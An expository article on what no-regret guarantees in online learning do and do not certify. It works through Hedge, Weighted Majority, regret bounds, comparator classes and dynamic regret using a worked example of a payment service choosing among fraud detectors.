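# What a no-regret guarantee certifies about a deployed AI system

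## What a regret bound states

In online learning, regret is the total loss of a system that keeps learning minus the total loss of the best fixed rule in a chosen set on the same data. A no-regret guarantee is a proof that, for any data, the average regret per decision has a limit of at most zero. Statisticians and game theorists found the first such guarantees in the 1950s, and computer scientists made them a basic tool of machine learning from the late 1980s on. Regret now also appears in a proposed legal test for pricing algorithms and in arguments for the safety of AI systems that keep training after deployment.

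The simplest setting in which such a proof is possible is called prediction with expert advice. It contains everything that later questions about the guarantee depend on: a set of rules, a record of data, a period of time and a way of counting losses.

### Ten fraud detectors

Take a payment service that owns ten fraud detectors. All ten are finished programs that no longer change. Each day is one round, and each round has the same four steps:

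1. The service chooses one of the ten detectors, possibly at random.
2. That detector screens the day's payments.
3. Investigators settle which of the day's contested payments were fraudulent, and the service works out how each of the ten detectors did, or would have done, on them.
4. The service adjusts how it will choose tomorrow.

Peng and Zhang (2022) describe the same daily cycle for experts in general in *Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space*. The learner is the service together with its method of choosing. The N = 10 detectors are the comparator class, also called the experts. T is the number of rounds. A detector's loss on a given day is a number from 0 to 1, here the share of contested payments that it judges wrongly.

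Write ℓ(t, i) for the loss of detector i on day t, and ℓ(t) for the loss of the learner on that day. If the learner picks its detector at random, ℓ(t) is its average loss over the possible picks. Regret after T rounds is then

Regret(T) = [ℓ(1) + … + ℓ(T)] − min over i of [ℓ(1, i) + … + ℓ(T, i)].

The first bracket is the learner's total loss. The second is the total loss a single detector would have had on the same recorded days, and the minimum is taken over the ten detectors. Nobody could have known on the first day which detector would have the lowest total after all T days. That detector's average loss per day is the best-in-class loss. Suppose the learner loses 900 units over 10,000 days and the best single detector would have lost 800. The regret is then 100 units, or 0.01 per day, and the best-in-class loss is 0.08.

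A learner has no regret if Regret(T) divided by T is guaranteed to have a limit of at most zero as T grows. Regret(T) itself may keep rising forever, as long as it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. It can also be negative, because the benchmark is a single detector used in every round, and a learner that happened to switch detectors at the right moments could beat it.

### The Hedge method and its bound

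The obvious policy for the service, using whichever detector has the lowest total loss so far, is exploitable because it is deterministic. Anyone who understands a deterministic policy can work out which detector it will use tomorrow. Fraudsters could then arrange for that detector to get every contested payment wrong while the other nine get them all right. After 10,000 days, the learner would have lost 10,000 units. The ten detectors' losses would also total 10,000, since only one erred each day, so the best detector would have lost at most 1,000. Regret would be at least 9,000 units, and average regret would stay at or above 0.9 units per day however long this continued.

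The standard remedy is to choose among the detectors at random and shift the probabilities gradually. *Hedge*, also known as multiplicative weights or exponential weights, gives every expert a starting weight of 1. In each round it picks an expert with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss). The learning rate η is a small positive number that sets how fast the weights respond to losses. With η = 0.043, a detector that has lost 30 units more than another has about 28 per cent of the other's weight. If the gap is 150 units, it has less than 0.2 per cent.

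For losses between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of √(8 ln N / T), the method satisfies

Regret(T) ≤ √(T ln N / 2),

where ln is the natural logarithm. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (2022) gives the bound in this form, with this learning rate. For ten detectors and 10,000 rounds, ln 10 is about 2.303, the product under the root is about 11,513, and the bound comes to about 107 units. Spread over 10,000 rounds, that is 1.1 percentage points per round. If the best detector misjudges 8 per cent of contested payments on average, the learner misjudges at most 9.1 per cent.

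Ten thousand daily rounds take more than 27 years. After one year, the same formula, with the learning rate set for 365 rounds, gives a bound of about 20 units, or 5.6 percentage points a day, which may be more than the difference between a good detector and a mediocre one. The bound per round is proportional to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. A service that chose every hour would reach 10,000 rounds in about fourteen months.

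The figure of 107 assumes that the service knows in advance how long it will run, because the learning rate depends on T. If the rate instead stays fixed however long the service runs, the learner is not no-regret in the strict sense, since the general bound ln N / η + ηT/8, divided by T, approaches η/8 instead of zero. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (Amir, Attias and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual solution, which is a rate that falls as √(ln N / t), where t is the current round. This rate does not require knowing T and keeps the regret on the order of √(T ln N), though with a larger constant factor.

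The bound also applies to the learner's average loss over its own random picks, so an actual run can do worse by chance. By a standard inequality for sums of bounded random terms, that extra loss stays below about 122 units over 10,000 rounds with 95 per cent probability. This limit is about as large as the regret itself.

The last condition is step 3 of the protocol, in which the service learns how all ten detectors would have done. A service that learns only how the detector it used did is said to have bandit feedback, and it has to use some rounds to try unpromising detectors to gather information. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, proves a bound for this case that is √N times his bound for full feedback. With ten detectors and 10,000 rounds, the two bounds are about 679 and 215 units.

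### The proof

The argument tracks one quantity, the total weight W of all the experts. It starts at N because each of the N experts starts with weight 1. Let L be the learner's total loss over T rounds and L* the total loss of the best expert.

In each round Hedge multiplies W by the average of exp(−η × loss), taken over the experts with the learner's own probabilities. A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, applies to any numbers between 0 and 1 and puts this average at no more than exp(−ηℓ(t) + η²/8), where ℓ(t) is the learner's loss in that round. Multiplying over all rounds gives the upper limit

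W(T) ≤ N × exp(−ηL + η²T/8).

A learner that loses a lot therefore drives the total weight down. But the total can never fall below the weight of any one expert, and the best expert ends with weight exp(−ηL*). That gives the lower limit

W(T) ≥ exp(−ηL*).

Putting the two together, taking logarithms and dividing by η leaves

L − L* ≤ ln N / η + ηT/8.

Increasing η shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The terms are equal at η = √(8 ln N / T), where their sum is √(T ln N / 2). Seldin uses the same argument with a looser inequality in the first step and gets √(2T ln N), which is exactly twice as large. He leaves the sharper constant as an exercise.

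Only the ten detectors have a term in W, so the calculation leaves out every other rule. That includes the policy of using one detector on weekdays and another at weekends, unless the service adds that policy to the list as an eleventh expert. The inequality holds even when every detector is bad, because L* can be any number from 0 to T and appears in the result only as the amount to subtract.

The same total weight also gives a lower bound on L. Because the exponential function is convex, W(T) is at least N × exp(−ηL), and because no expert's loss is below L*, W(T) is at most N × exp(−ηL*). Hence L is at least L*. With a constant learning rate, Hedge's expected loss is therefore at least the best detector's and at most 107 units more.

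In the worst case, the method does not do much better than the bound of 107. Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, construct sequences on which the regret approaches √(T ln N / 2) as T grows, for any constant learning rate and every even number of experts. For ten detectors and 10,000 rounds, their construction would split the detectors into two teams of five, let the teams do well in alternate rounds for the first 9,000 rounds, and then let one detector do well in every remaining round. Hedge does not settle on a detector during the first phase, and then takes time to shift its weight to the one that keeps doing well.

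No other method can avoid regret of this order. Seldin gives the standard argument, in which fair coin tosses decide every loss. Every learner then has an expected loss of T/2, as does each expert, but the expert that turns out best loses less, by about √(T ln N / 2) on average when N and T are both large. Regret therefore partly measures the advantage of choosing the best expert in hindsight, and positive regret need not mean that the learner failed to use available information.

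### Where the idea came from

James Hannan, a statistician at Michigan State University, published the founding result in 1957 in *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Repeated Play*. He had been a US Army weather forecaster during the Second World War. In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), he recalls searching the records for days that resembled the present one and forecasting whatever had followed. His interviewers point out that his later theory applies directly to choosing the best forecaster from a record of past errors. Hannan's strategy smooths the player's response to the opponent's past moves, whereas the older method of fictitious play responds to them exactly. The smoothing serves the same purpose as the gradual weights in Hedge.

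David Blackwell reached the same result by a different method. His 1956 approachability theory deals with games in which a player receives several payoffs at once, and it gives conditions under which the player can steer the long-run averages of those payoffs into a chosen region. The regrets against each of N fixed rules can serve as the payoffs, with the target region being where none of them is positive. According to Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, Blackwell alerted Hannan to the connection.

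For decades, few people outside Hannan's circle knew the details of his paper, partly because of its cryptic style and notation, according to his interviewers. Computer scientists came to the problem independently. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth published their weighted majority method in 1989, and further work by Volodya Vovk and by Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors followed in the 1990s. *Online Learning with Many Experts* (2017) credits all three lines of work with what it treats as one algorithm under several names. Sources also differ on who deserves credit for the sharp bound. Gravin and colleagues credit Cesa-Bianchi and co-authors, while *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* credits Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire, who named Hedge. Economists still call the no-regret property Hannan consistency.

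### A guarantee for every sequence

The proof used two facts about the losses. They lie between 0 and 1, and the learner settles its probabilities for a round before it sees that round's losses. Nothing in it says where the losses come from. They may follow a stable pattern for years and then reverse, or an opponent who has read the source code may choose them, and the bound of 107 units still holds on the sequence that results. (If the learner's own choices change the later losses, the inequality survives but the comparison with a fixed detector means something different.)

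This is why researchers value the guarantee. Most guarantees in machine learning cover a system that stays fixed after training, and they rest on the assumption that future cases come from the same source as the training cases. Seldin points out that such guarantees break down when the source changes, and also when deployment itself changes the environment. His example is a forecast of congestion on a network link, which becomes wrong as soon as the operator uses it to reroute traffic. For adversarial change, he cites spam filtering, where senders alter their messages to get past the filter. Payment fraud is similar, because a detector that does well this year gives criminals a reason to change their methods next year.

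An algorithm that protects against the worst case can still have low regret when the losses are more predictable. Amir and colleagues study experts whose losses are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, with a gap of Δ between the average losses of the best expert and the runner-up. They show that multiplicative weights with a falling learning rate has expected regret of the order of (ln N)/Δ against the expert with the lowest average loss, and this does not grow with T. If someone tampers with the losses the algorithm observes, the regret rises roughly by the total amount of tampering. The algorithm does not need Δ or the amount of tampering as inputs.

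The older kind of guarantee puts an upper limit on each detector's error rate, which a regret bound does not. Suppose the service tests its ten detectors on 10,000 past payments, drawn independently, and that future payments come from the same source. Seldin's formula for choosing among a finite number of rules then implies, with 95 per cent confidence, that no detector's true error rate exceeds its measured rate by more than about 1.6 percentage points, so a detector that got 8 per cent wrong in the test will get at most about 9.6 per cent wrong in use. The service can compare that limit with a requirement, but the guarantee no longer applies once the fraudsters change their methods. Hedge's bound still holds then, but it only limits the service's loss to 1.1 percentage points more than the best detector's, and the service learns the best detector's loss only over time.

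## How a learner can have no regret and fail in every round

Dividing Hedge's guarantee by the number of rounds gives a limit on the learner's average loss, and that limit is a sum of two terms:

average loss ≤ best-in-class loss + √(ln N / (2T)).

The second term is the regret bound per round, which shrinks towards zero as T grows. The first is whatever the best of the N experts loses on the data that arrive, and a longer run does nothing to reduce it. For ten detectors, with the learning rate set for each length of run, the limits come to:

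| Best-in-class loss | Limit after 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds | After 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 18.7% | 9.1% | 8.1% |
| 60% | 70.7% | 61.1% | 60.1% |

The regret term is the same in both rows, so a service in the second row has as strong a no-regret guarantee as one in the first, even though it misjudges most of its contested payments.

Hedge also cannot do much better than the best expert in a poor class. This followed from the proof for a constant learning rate, and *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning* (Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2021) extends this kind of result to learning rates that fall over time. For the standard version of Hedge that does not need to know T, the paper shows that regret lies between −½√(T ln N) and √(T ln N) on every sequence. With ten detectors and 10,000 rounds, that is between −76 and 152 units, so if the best detector loses 60 per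 cent, the service loses between 59.2 and 61.5 per cent. Algorithms that track a changing best expert can do much better than any single expert, but the paper also shows that a broad family of standard methods cannot.

### A fraud that every detector misses

Suppose fraudsters invent a scheme that all ten detectors pass as genuine, and every contested payment from then on belongs to it. Each detector then has a loss of 1 every day, and so does the service, whichever detector it uses. After T days, the service's regret is T − T = 0.

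Every way of choosing among the ten detectors has zero regret here, including Hedge, always using the same detector, and picking whichever did worst last year. Hedge also stops learning, because it multiplies all ten weights by the same factor each day, which leaves its probabilities unchanged.

A less extreme version of the problem is harder to notice. Regret depends only on differences between the options, so a weakness they all share does not affect it. Amir and colleagues use the fact that adding the same amount to every expert's loss in a round changes neither the regret nor the probabilities that multiplicative weights assigns. The service in the example lost 900 units over 10,000 days, while its best detector would have lost 800. If a shared blind spot adds 0.5 to every detector's loss each day (and no loss goes above 1), the totals become 5,900 and 5,800. Average loss rises from 9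 to 59 per cent, but regret is still 100 units.

The word "expert" can obscure this. In his lecture slides *Online learning*, Blum (2020) warns that an expert here is "someone with an opinion", who doesn't have to know anything. Charikar (2013) notes in *Learning from Experts* that if every expert makes many mistakes, the algorithm may make many too.

### A pattern outside the class

In the next example, the experts are never all wrong at once, and a very simple rule would make no mistakes. Each round consists of one payment, labelled 0 if genuine and 1 if fraudulent, and the labels alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. The comparator class holds two experts, "approve everything" and "block everything". Over 10,000 rounds, each is wrong 5,000 times.

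A learner that tosses a fair coin in every round also makes an expected 5,000 errors, so its expected regret is zero. Hedge, with its learning rate set for two experts and 10,000 rounds, makes an expected 5,029 errors or so, because after each genuine payment it is slightly more likely to approve than block the fraudulent one that follows. Its expected regret of about 29 is well within its bound of 59. A rule that approves in odd rounds and blocks in even ones makes no errors. It would have a regret of −5,000, but a no-regret guarantee does not require the learner to find it. Adding the rule to the class would help here, but would also increase the regret bound.

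In *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (2013), a player without regret cannot think that, knowing how often each outcome occurred, it would have done better to repeat one fixed action. Here half the labels are 0 and half are 1, and knowing this doesn't improve either constant rule. All the useful information is in the order of the labels, which neither rule can use, so the pattern makes no difference to regret.

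This failure shows up under a stricter benchmark. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) also defines dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best decision in each round. One of the two constant rules is right each time, so the coin-tosser's dynamic regret is 5,000. But in the new-fraud example, dynamic regret is still zero because no detector is right on any day. No learner can guarantee low dynamic regret, because if fair coin tosses set the labels, every learner will be wrong half the time on average, while one of the two constant rules is right in each round.

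### A good learner with growing regret

A learner can also perform well and still fail the no-regret test. Suppose one of the ten detectors never errs and the learner errs in one round out of every hundred. After 10,000 rounds its regret is 100 units, below Hedge's bound of 107. After a million rounds its regret is 10,000 units, well above Hedge's bound of 1,073. Its average regret stays at 0.01 however long the process runs, so it is not a no-regret learner.

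The system's 1 per cent error rate may be acceptable. Its regret grows in proportion to T only because the class contains a comparator with an even lower error rate. A buyer who compared systems by regret alone would reject this one and accept the coin-tosser, which errs 50 per cent of the time. Comparing regret makes sense only between learners that face the same data and the same comparator class.

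### The limit in the Weighted Majority bound

The earliest of these algorithms in computer science has a guarantee in which the dependence on the best expert is easy to see. In Weighted Majority, every expert predicts 0 or 1 in each round, and the learner adopts the prediction with more total weight behind it. It then halves the weight of every expert that was wrong. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, prove a general mistake bound for such schemes. Charikar's lecture notes give the version with halving:

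M ≤ 2.41 (m + log₂ N),

where M is the learner's number of mistakes and m the best expert's.

The proof again tracks the total weight. Whenever the learner errs, the experts who predicted wrongly held at least half of the total weight, so halving their weights leaves at most three quarters of the total. After M mistakes, the total is at most N × (3/4)^M. It is also at least (1/2)^m, the final weight of the best expert, who made m mistakes. Combining the two limits and taking logarithms gives the bound, where 2.41 is 1/log₂(4/3), rounded.

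With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound limits the learner to 8 mistakes if the best expert never errs. If the best expert errs in 8 per cent of rounds, the learner may err in about 19 per cent. At 20 per cent, where Blum already calls the bound "not so good", the limit is about 48 per cent, hardly better than tossing a coin. Once the best expert errs in more than about 41 per cent of rounds, the bound exceeds the number of rounds and so rules nothing out.

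This weakness arises partly because the algorithm is deterministic, so an opponent can make it err in every round. The better of the two constant rules errs in at most half of those rounds. Hence, as *Better Bounds for the Distributed Experts Problem* (2026) notes, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee fewer than twice as many mistakes as the best expert makes.

Random choice removes that factor. Charikar shows that a randomized version makes at most 1.39m + 2 ln N mistakes in expectation if it halves the weights of mistaken experts, and about 1.15m + 4 ln N if it multiplies them by three quarters. If the best expert has an 8 per cent error rate, this lowers the limit on the learner's error rate from 19 per cent to 11 and then to 9. Smaller weight reductions can bring the multiplier of m as close to 1 as desired, but never below it.

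### Why "no-regret" sounds like "near-optimal"

In some neighbouring fields, a no-regret system does perform almost as well as possible, because researchers there define regret against a different benchmark. Many readers assume the term means the same here too.

One such field is the study of stochastic bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions, or arms, each of which gives a random reward with a fixed but unknown mean. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) defines regret over T rounds as T times the highest mean, minus the sum of the means of the arms the learner chose. Under the model's assumptions, no strategy has an expected reward above the highest mean in any round. Low regret therefore implies near-optimal performance, but only among the available arms, so a learner choosing among ten detectors with the same blind spot will have that blind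 spot even if its regret is low.

Reinforcement learning usually models the environment as a Markov decision process, in which the current state and the chosen action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines a policy's regret as the gap between its expected return and that of an optimal policy with access to the true environment. The overview takes this optimal policy from "some policy class". Even by this definition, then, small regret shows that a learner is close to the best anyone could do with full knowledge of the environment only if that class includes a truly optimal policy.

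A learner's regret can differ between the two benchmarks even on the same data. When fair coin tosses decide every loss, every expert has an expected loss of ½ per round, so every learner has zero regret by the bandit definition, which some authors call pseudo-regret to distinguish it from regret in hindsight. Over 10,000 rounds, however, a learner's expected regret against the luckiest of ten experts is about 77 units. Slivkins uses a similar example to show that the strongest bounds for pseudo-regret do not carry over in general to regret in hindsight.

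Another variant, policy regret, is meant for environments that react to the learner. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) defines it and argues that it fits the intuitive meaning of "regret" better than the standard definition does. A claim that a system has no regret is therefore incomplete unless it states the benchmark.

### What makes the promise absolute

Littlestone and Warmuth distinguished relative results, which, whatever the data, limit the learner's mistakes as a function of the pool members' mistakes, from absolute results, which limit the learner's mistakes directly but only under particular assumptions about the data. They write that, to use a relative result, one wants a pool with at least one member that makes few mistakes on the input.

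The strongest assumption of this kind is realizability, which means that some rule, or expert, in the class never makes a mistake. The *halving* algorithm relies on this assumption. It follows the majority of the experts that have made no mistakes so far, so each time it errs, it eliminates at least half of them. The perfect expert always remains, so the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes with N experts, however many rounds there are. That is at most 3 mistakes with ten experts and 19 with a million. Lecture notes from the University of Washington give the same result as a regret bound, since the best expert's loss is zero and regret therefore equals the learner's total mistakes.

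If the assumption is false, halving can leave no experts to vote, because it removes even an excellent expert after a single error. Littlestone and Warmuth designed Weighted Majority for that situation.

A weaker assumption, that some rule in the class errs rarely, lowers both terms of the sum. Slivkins proves that Hedge's regret is at most 2√(2U ln N) when the learner knows in advance that the best expert's total loss will be at most U. If the payment service knew that one of its ten detectors would lose at most 100 units over 10,000 rounds, its regret would be at most about 43 units instead of 107, and its average loss would be at most about 1.4 per cent.

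Test results can replace an assumption about the class, but only if new payments are assumed to come from the same source as the tested ones. The service's expected loss over its next 10,000 rounds is then at most about 10.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This is the 9.6 per cent limit from the earlier test on past payments plus Hedge's 1.1 percentage points.

### What regret adds to a measured loss

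The operator of a service that has run for 10,000 rounds can count the service's losses. Suppose they come to 6,100 units, or 61 per cent. This total is more informative about past performance than any regret bound, and calculating it requires no knowledge of the comparator class.

The bound implies that the service needs better detectors. Hedge's expected loss is at most 107 units above the best detector's, so each of the ten would have lost at least about 5,993 units, leaving aside the luck of the learner's random picks. Replacing the learner with any one of them would barely have helped. If investigators have worked out every detector's loss each day, the service can see this in its records without the theorem. The theorem is more useful under bandit feedback, where the service sees only the loss of the detector it used. Seldin's bound for that case, about 679 units, implies that every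 detector would have lost at least about 5,421, although the service never observed most of those losses.

If the next 10,000 rounds resemble the last, the measured loss is already a good forecast of future loss, and a regret bound adds little. If fraudsters change their methods, the measured loss may be worthless as a forecast, but Hedge's bound still applies to a learner restarted for the new period. The bound protects the service as long as at least one of the ten detectors can recognize the new methods. If none can, the service's loss can rise from 9 per cent in one period to 100 per cent in the next, even though the regret bound holds in both.

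## How the choice of comparators changes the guarantee

If all ten of a payment service's detectors miss a new kind of fraud, the service can add more detectors. Hedge's regret bound, √(T ln N / 2), grows only with the square root of the logarithm of N, the number of detectors. Still, a larger class improves the guarantee only if it lowers the best-in-class loss by more than it raises the regret bound.

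Adding a comparator can greatly lower the limit on the learner's errors. On the alternating payments described earlier, Hedge's limit over 10,000 rounds was 5,059 errors when the only rules were "approve everything" and "block everything". Adding the rule that approves in odd rounds and blocks in even ones raises the regret bound from 59 to 74 errors. But the new rule makes no errors, so the limit on the learner's errors falls to 74.

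### The price of a larger class

Over 10,000 rounds, Hedge's bound grows with the class as follows:

| Comparator class | N | Regret bound | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten detectors | 10 | 107 | 1.1 points |
| A million detectors | 1,000,000 | 263 | 2.6 points |
| "Approve" or "block", set separately for each of 1,000 merchants | 2^1,000 | 1,862 | 18.6 points |
| Every possible sequence of 10,000 decisions to approve or block | 2^10,000 | 5,887 | 58.9 points |

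Comparing the service with a million detectors instead of ten raises the regret bound by about 1.6 percentage points per round. The larger set therefore reduces the service's guaranteed maximum loss only if the best of the million loses at least about 1.6 points less per round than the best of the ten.

The rules in the third row treat all of a merchant's payments alike. If each merchant receives ten payments, running Hedge on this class is equivalent to running a separate Hedge for each merchant, with two rules and ten rounds. Each has a bound of 1.86 units, and the thousand bounds add up to the 1,862 in the table. The total is large because ten payments provide little evidence about how to treat a merchant.

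The last class contains every possible sequence of decisions, so one of its members is right in every round and the best-in-class loss is zero. This is the most demanding benchmark possible, yet the resulting guarantee allows the learner to err in 58.9 per cent of rounds, which is worse than guessing. With this class, Hedge learns nothing from past payments and decides each new one by tossing a fair coin, because the sequences that approve the next payment and the sequences that block it always each have half of the total weight.

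In the worst case, every algorithm's regret grows with ln N. When fair coin tosses decide every loss, the luckiest expert in a larger class tends to have a lower total loss. Over 10,000 rounds, the luckiest of a million experts loses about 240 units less than the expected 5,000, while the luckiest of ten loses about 77 less. None of them is better than the others at predicting the next round. *Optimal Non-Asymptotic Lower Bound on the Minimax Regret* (2015) proves a lower bound for finite numbers of rounds and experts that has the same leading constant as Hedge's upper bound in the limit. However, the bound is loose for a million experts and 10,000 rounds, where it gives only about 21 units.

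Enlarging the comparator class weakens the guarantee far more under bandit feedback. For that case, Seldin proves a regret bound of √(2TN ln N), where T is the number of rounds and N is the number of detectors. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound reaches 10,000 units at about 755 detectors. That is the largest regret possible, so with more detectors the bound no longer excludes any outcome.

The best achievable regret is lower when many rules choose among a few actions, because trying an action gives information about every rule that recommended it. Suppose a million rules choose among four responses to a payment, such as approving it, delaying it, asking for identification or blocking it. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, prove that the best achievable regret for N experts and K actions over T rounds is of the order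 of √(TK ln(N/K)), matching a known upper bound. In this example, with T = 10,000, that is about 705 units before a constant factor.

### Classes that no learner can handle

For an infinite class, ln N is infinite and Hedge's bound is useless. Other methods give good guarantees for some infinite classes, but some very simple ones have none.

Suppose a program gives each payment a risk score between 0 and 1, and each rule in the class blocks every payment that scores above some threshold. There is one rule for every possible threshold. An opponent can defeat any deterministic learner as follows:

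1. The opponent sends a payment with a score of 0.5 and makes the learner's decision wrong, whatever it is.
2. If the payment was genuine, thresholds of 0.5 and above still fit the record, so the next payment scores 0.75. If it was fraudulent, thresholds below 0.5 still fit, and the next payment scores 0.25.
3. The opponent continues in the same way, each time choosing a score in the middle of the thresholds that remain.

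The learner errs in every round, although after each round some threshold would have made no errors so far. If the learner chooses at random, the opponent can flip a coin to decide whether each payment is fraudulent. The learner then errs in half of the rounds on average, while some threshold still makes no errors. The learner's expected regret over 10,000 rounds is 5,000 units, and its average regret per round stays at 0.5 however many rounds are played.

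The Littlestone dimension measures how long an opponent can keep forcing mistakes. It is the greatest depth of a complete binary tree of cases, with a branch for each label, in which every path agrees with some rule in the class. For thresholds on a line, the dimension is infinite. For a class of N rules, it is at most log₂ N, because a tree of depth d has 2^d paths and each needs a different rule. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) recounts Nick Littlestone's result that, when some rule in the class is perfect, the lowest number of mistakes a deterministic learner can guarantee equals this dimension.

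*Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) proves that, even when no rule is perfect, a class has a no-regret learner if and only if the same dimension is finite, however many labels there are. With two labels, the best achievable regret is of order L + √(TL), where L is the dimension and takes the place of ln N in the bound for a finite class. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) refines this to order L + √(kL) when the best rule makes k mistakes.

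Thresholds are easy to learn when payments come independently from one fixed source, so the difficulty comes from requiring a guarantee on every sequence. It also depends on the scores having unlimited precision. If the program rounds its scores to three decimals, only 1,002 threshold rules remain. Their Littlestone dimension is at most 9, and Hedge's bound over 10,000 rounds is about 186 units.

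Outside help can also make the class learnable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the learner may ask a mentor what to do. The paper's algorithm learns thresholds on arbitrary input sequences while asking in a share of rounds that shrinks towards zero.

### Benchmark inflation

A seller can truthfully claim that a system is "almost as good as the best of a million detectors" even if most of those detectors are poor. Enlarging the comparator class to make a guarantee sound stronger can be called benchmark inflation, though the term is not standard. Adding comparators raises the regret bound and may not add a better rule.

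Adding a million detectors that each misjudge 60 per cent of contested payments to the original ten makes the guarantee sound more impressive but weakens it. The best detector still misjudges 8 per cent, but the regret bound over 10,000 rounds rises from 107 to 263 units, which raises the limit on the service's average loss from 9.1 to 10.6 per cent.

The padding can also make Hedge perform worse. Suppose that nine of the original ten detectors also misjudge 60 per cent, and that each detector's loss stays constant from day to day. Over the whole period, Hedge loses about 54 units more than the best detector when it uses the original ten, and about 132 units more with the padding, even though its learning rate is then higher. With the padding, Hedge starts by giving the good detector a probability of about one in a million, and that probability takes more than eight months of daily rounds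 to reach one half.

Unequal starting weights limit how much a larger class weakens the guarantee. *Regret to the Best vs. Regret to the Average* (Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues, 2007) describes a version of exponential weights that starts from any chosen distribution over the experts. In the proof of Hedge's bound, ln N then becomes ln(1/p), where p is an expert's starting probability. If the service divides half of the starting probability equally among the original ten and the other half among the million, and tunes its learning rate for the ten, its regret is at most about 122 units to the best of the ten and about 358 to the best of the million. A large class can therefore come with a strong guarantee for a few members, but the operator has to choose them before seeing the data.

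### A class that is too weak

A seller can also make regret look good by choosing poor comparators. The service in the earlier example loses 900 units over 10,000 rounds, 100 more than the best of its ten current detectors. Against a set of retired detectors, the best of which would have lost 2,500, its regret is −1,600. If someone then adds to the current ten a new detector that would have lost only 300, the regret becomes 600, although the service still loses the same 900 units.

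For some comparators, low regret requires no learning. Even-Dar and colleagues point out that a learner can have zero regret relative to the average of the experts by always giving each expert equal probability. If the comparator class has only one member, always using that member also gives zero regret.

Padding the class raises the regret bound, which anyone who knows N can see. A weak class can't be detected from the regret figure alone, because a few poor rules give a low bound. A buyer who also knows the loss of the best rule in the class can detect the problem. The best of the retired detectors loses 25 per cent, so a system with a regret of −1,600 units over 10,000 rounds loses 9 per cent. That regret is not evidence of a good system when an available detector loses 8 per cent.

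### Comparators that change over time

A single fixed detector may be a poor benchmark for a service whose opponents change their methods every few months. Using one detector until March and another afterwards may work far better than using either throughout. The service can include such schedules in the comparison by treating each one as an expert.

The number of schedules is large but manageable. With ten detectors, 10,000 rounds and at most ten switches, there are about 10^44. Almost all of them use all ten switches, and those number C(9,999, 10) × 10 × 9^10, where the first factor counts the ways to place the switches and the rest counts the ways to choose the detectors. Their logarithm is about 101, so Hedge's bound is about 712 units. Allowing more switches raises it quickly:

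| Switches allowed | Regret bound per round |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 points |
| 10 | 7.1 points |
| 100 | 19.7 points |
| 1,000 | 52.2 points |

The regret bound is six points per round larger against a benchmark that changes detectors ten times in 27 years than against a fixed one. The larger bound is worthwhile if the best schedule with ten switches loses at least six points per round less than the best single detector, as it might if each new fraud method defeated most of the detectors. A schedule that switches every ten days would have to beat the best single detector by more than 50 points per round.

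The learner does not need to store 10^44 weights, which no computer could do. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth showed in 1998 that one weight per detector is enough if the learner redistributes a small share of each detector's weight among the others after each round. A detector that has done badly for years then keeps enough weight to recover quickly when it starts doing well.

For decisions that can vary continuously, such as a blocking threshold, the distance that the comparator moves replaces the number of switches. Dynamic regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of a changing sequence of decisions, u(1), …, u(T). The version used earlier, with the best decision in each round, is the most demanding case. The path length P adds up the distances between successive decisions in the sequence:

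P = |u(2) − u(1)| + … + |u(T) − u(T−1)|.

*Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) gives an algorithm with dynamic regret of order √(T(1 + P)), where P is the comparator's total movement. This order is the best possible, and it holds even if every change to the learner's own decision counts as an added loss. With P = 0 it reduces to the usual √T for a fixed comparator. A threshold that moves by a total of 3 doubles the bound, and one that moves by 99 makes it ten times as large. If the comparator moves by a fixed amount in every round, P and the bound both grow in proportion to T, and the bound no longer shows that average regret vanishes. *Best of Both Worlds Guarantees for Smoothed Online Quadratic Optimization* (2023) notes that such results rest on the strong assumption that the set of possible decisions is bounded.

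The comparators in swap regret follow the learner's own choices but systematically replace some of them. For example, one comparator might use the fourth detector whenever the learner used the second. Some work on pricing algorithms calls swap regret "calibrated regret."

### Low regret and a constant competitive ratio

Researchers who study systems with switching costs often prefer the competitive ratio to regret. *A Tale of Two Metrics* (Andrew, Barman and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a data centre that decides how many servers to keep running, where each round's cost includes energy, delay and switching servers on or off. The competitive ratio compares the algorithm's total cost with that of the best plan made with full knowledge of the future, and this plan can change from round to round. If an algorithm has a ratio of 3, its total cost is never more than three times that of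 the plan, plus a constant.

The competitive ratio can be demanding because the comparator may switch as often as it likes, but it can also be lax because the loss it allows the algorithm grows in proportion to the comparator's. If the best plan has a total loss of 800, a ratio of 3 allows the algorithm 2,400. According to Andrew and colleagues, low regret shows that a controller is no riskier than a fixed setting, whereas a low ratio shows that it is nearly as good as the best sequence of changing settings.

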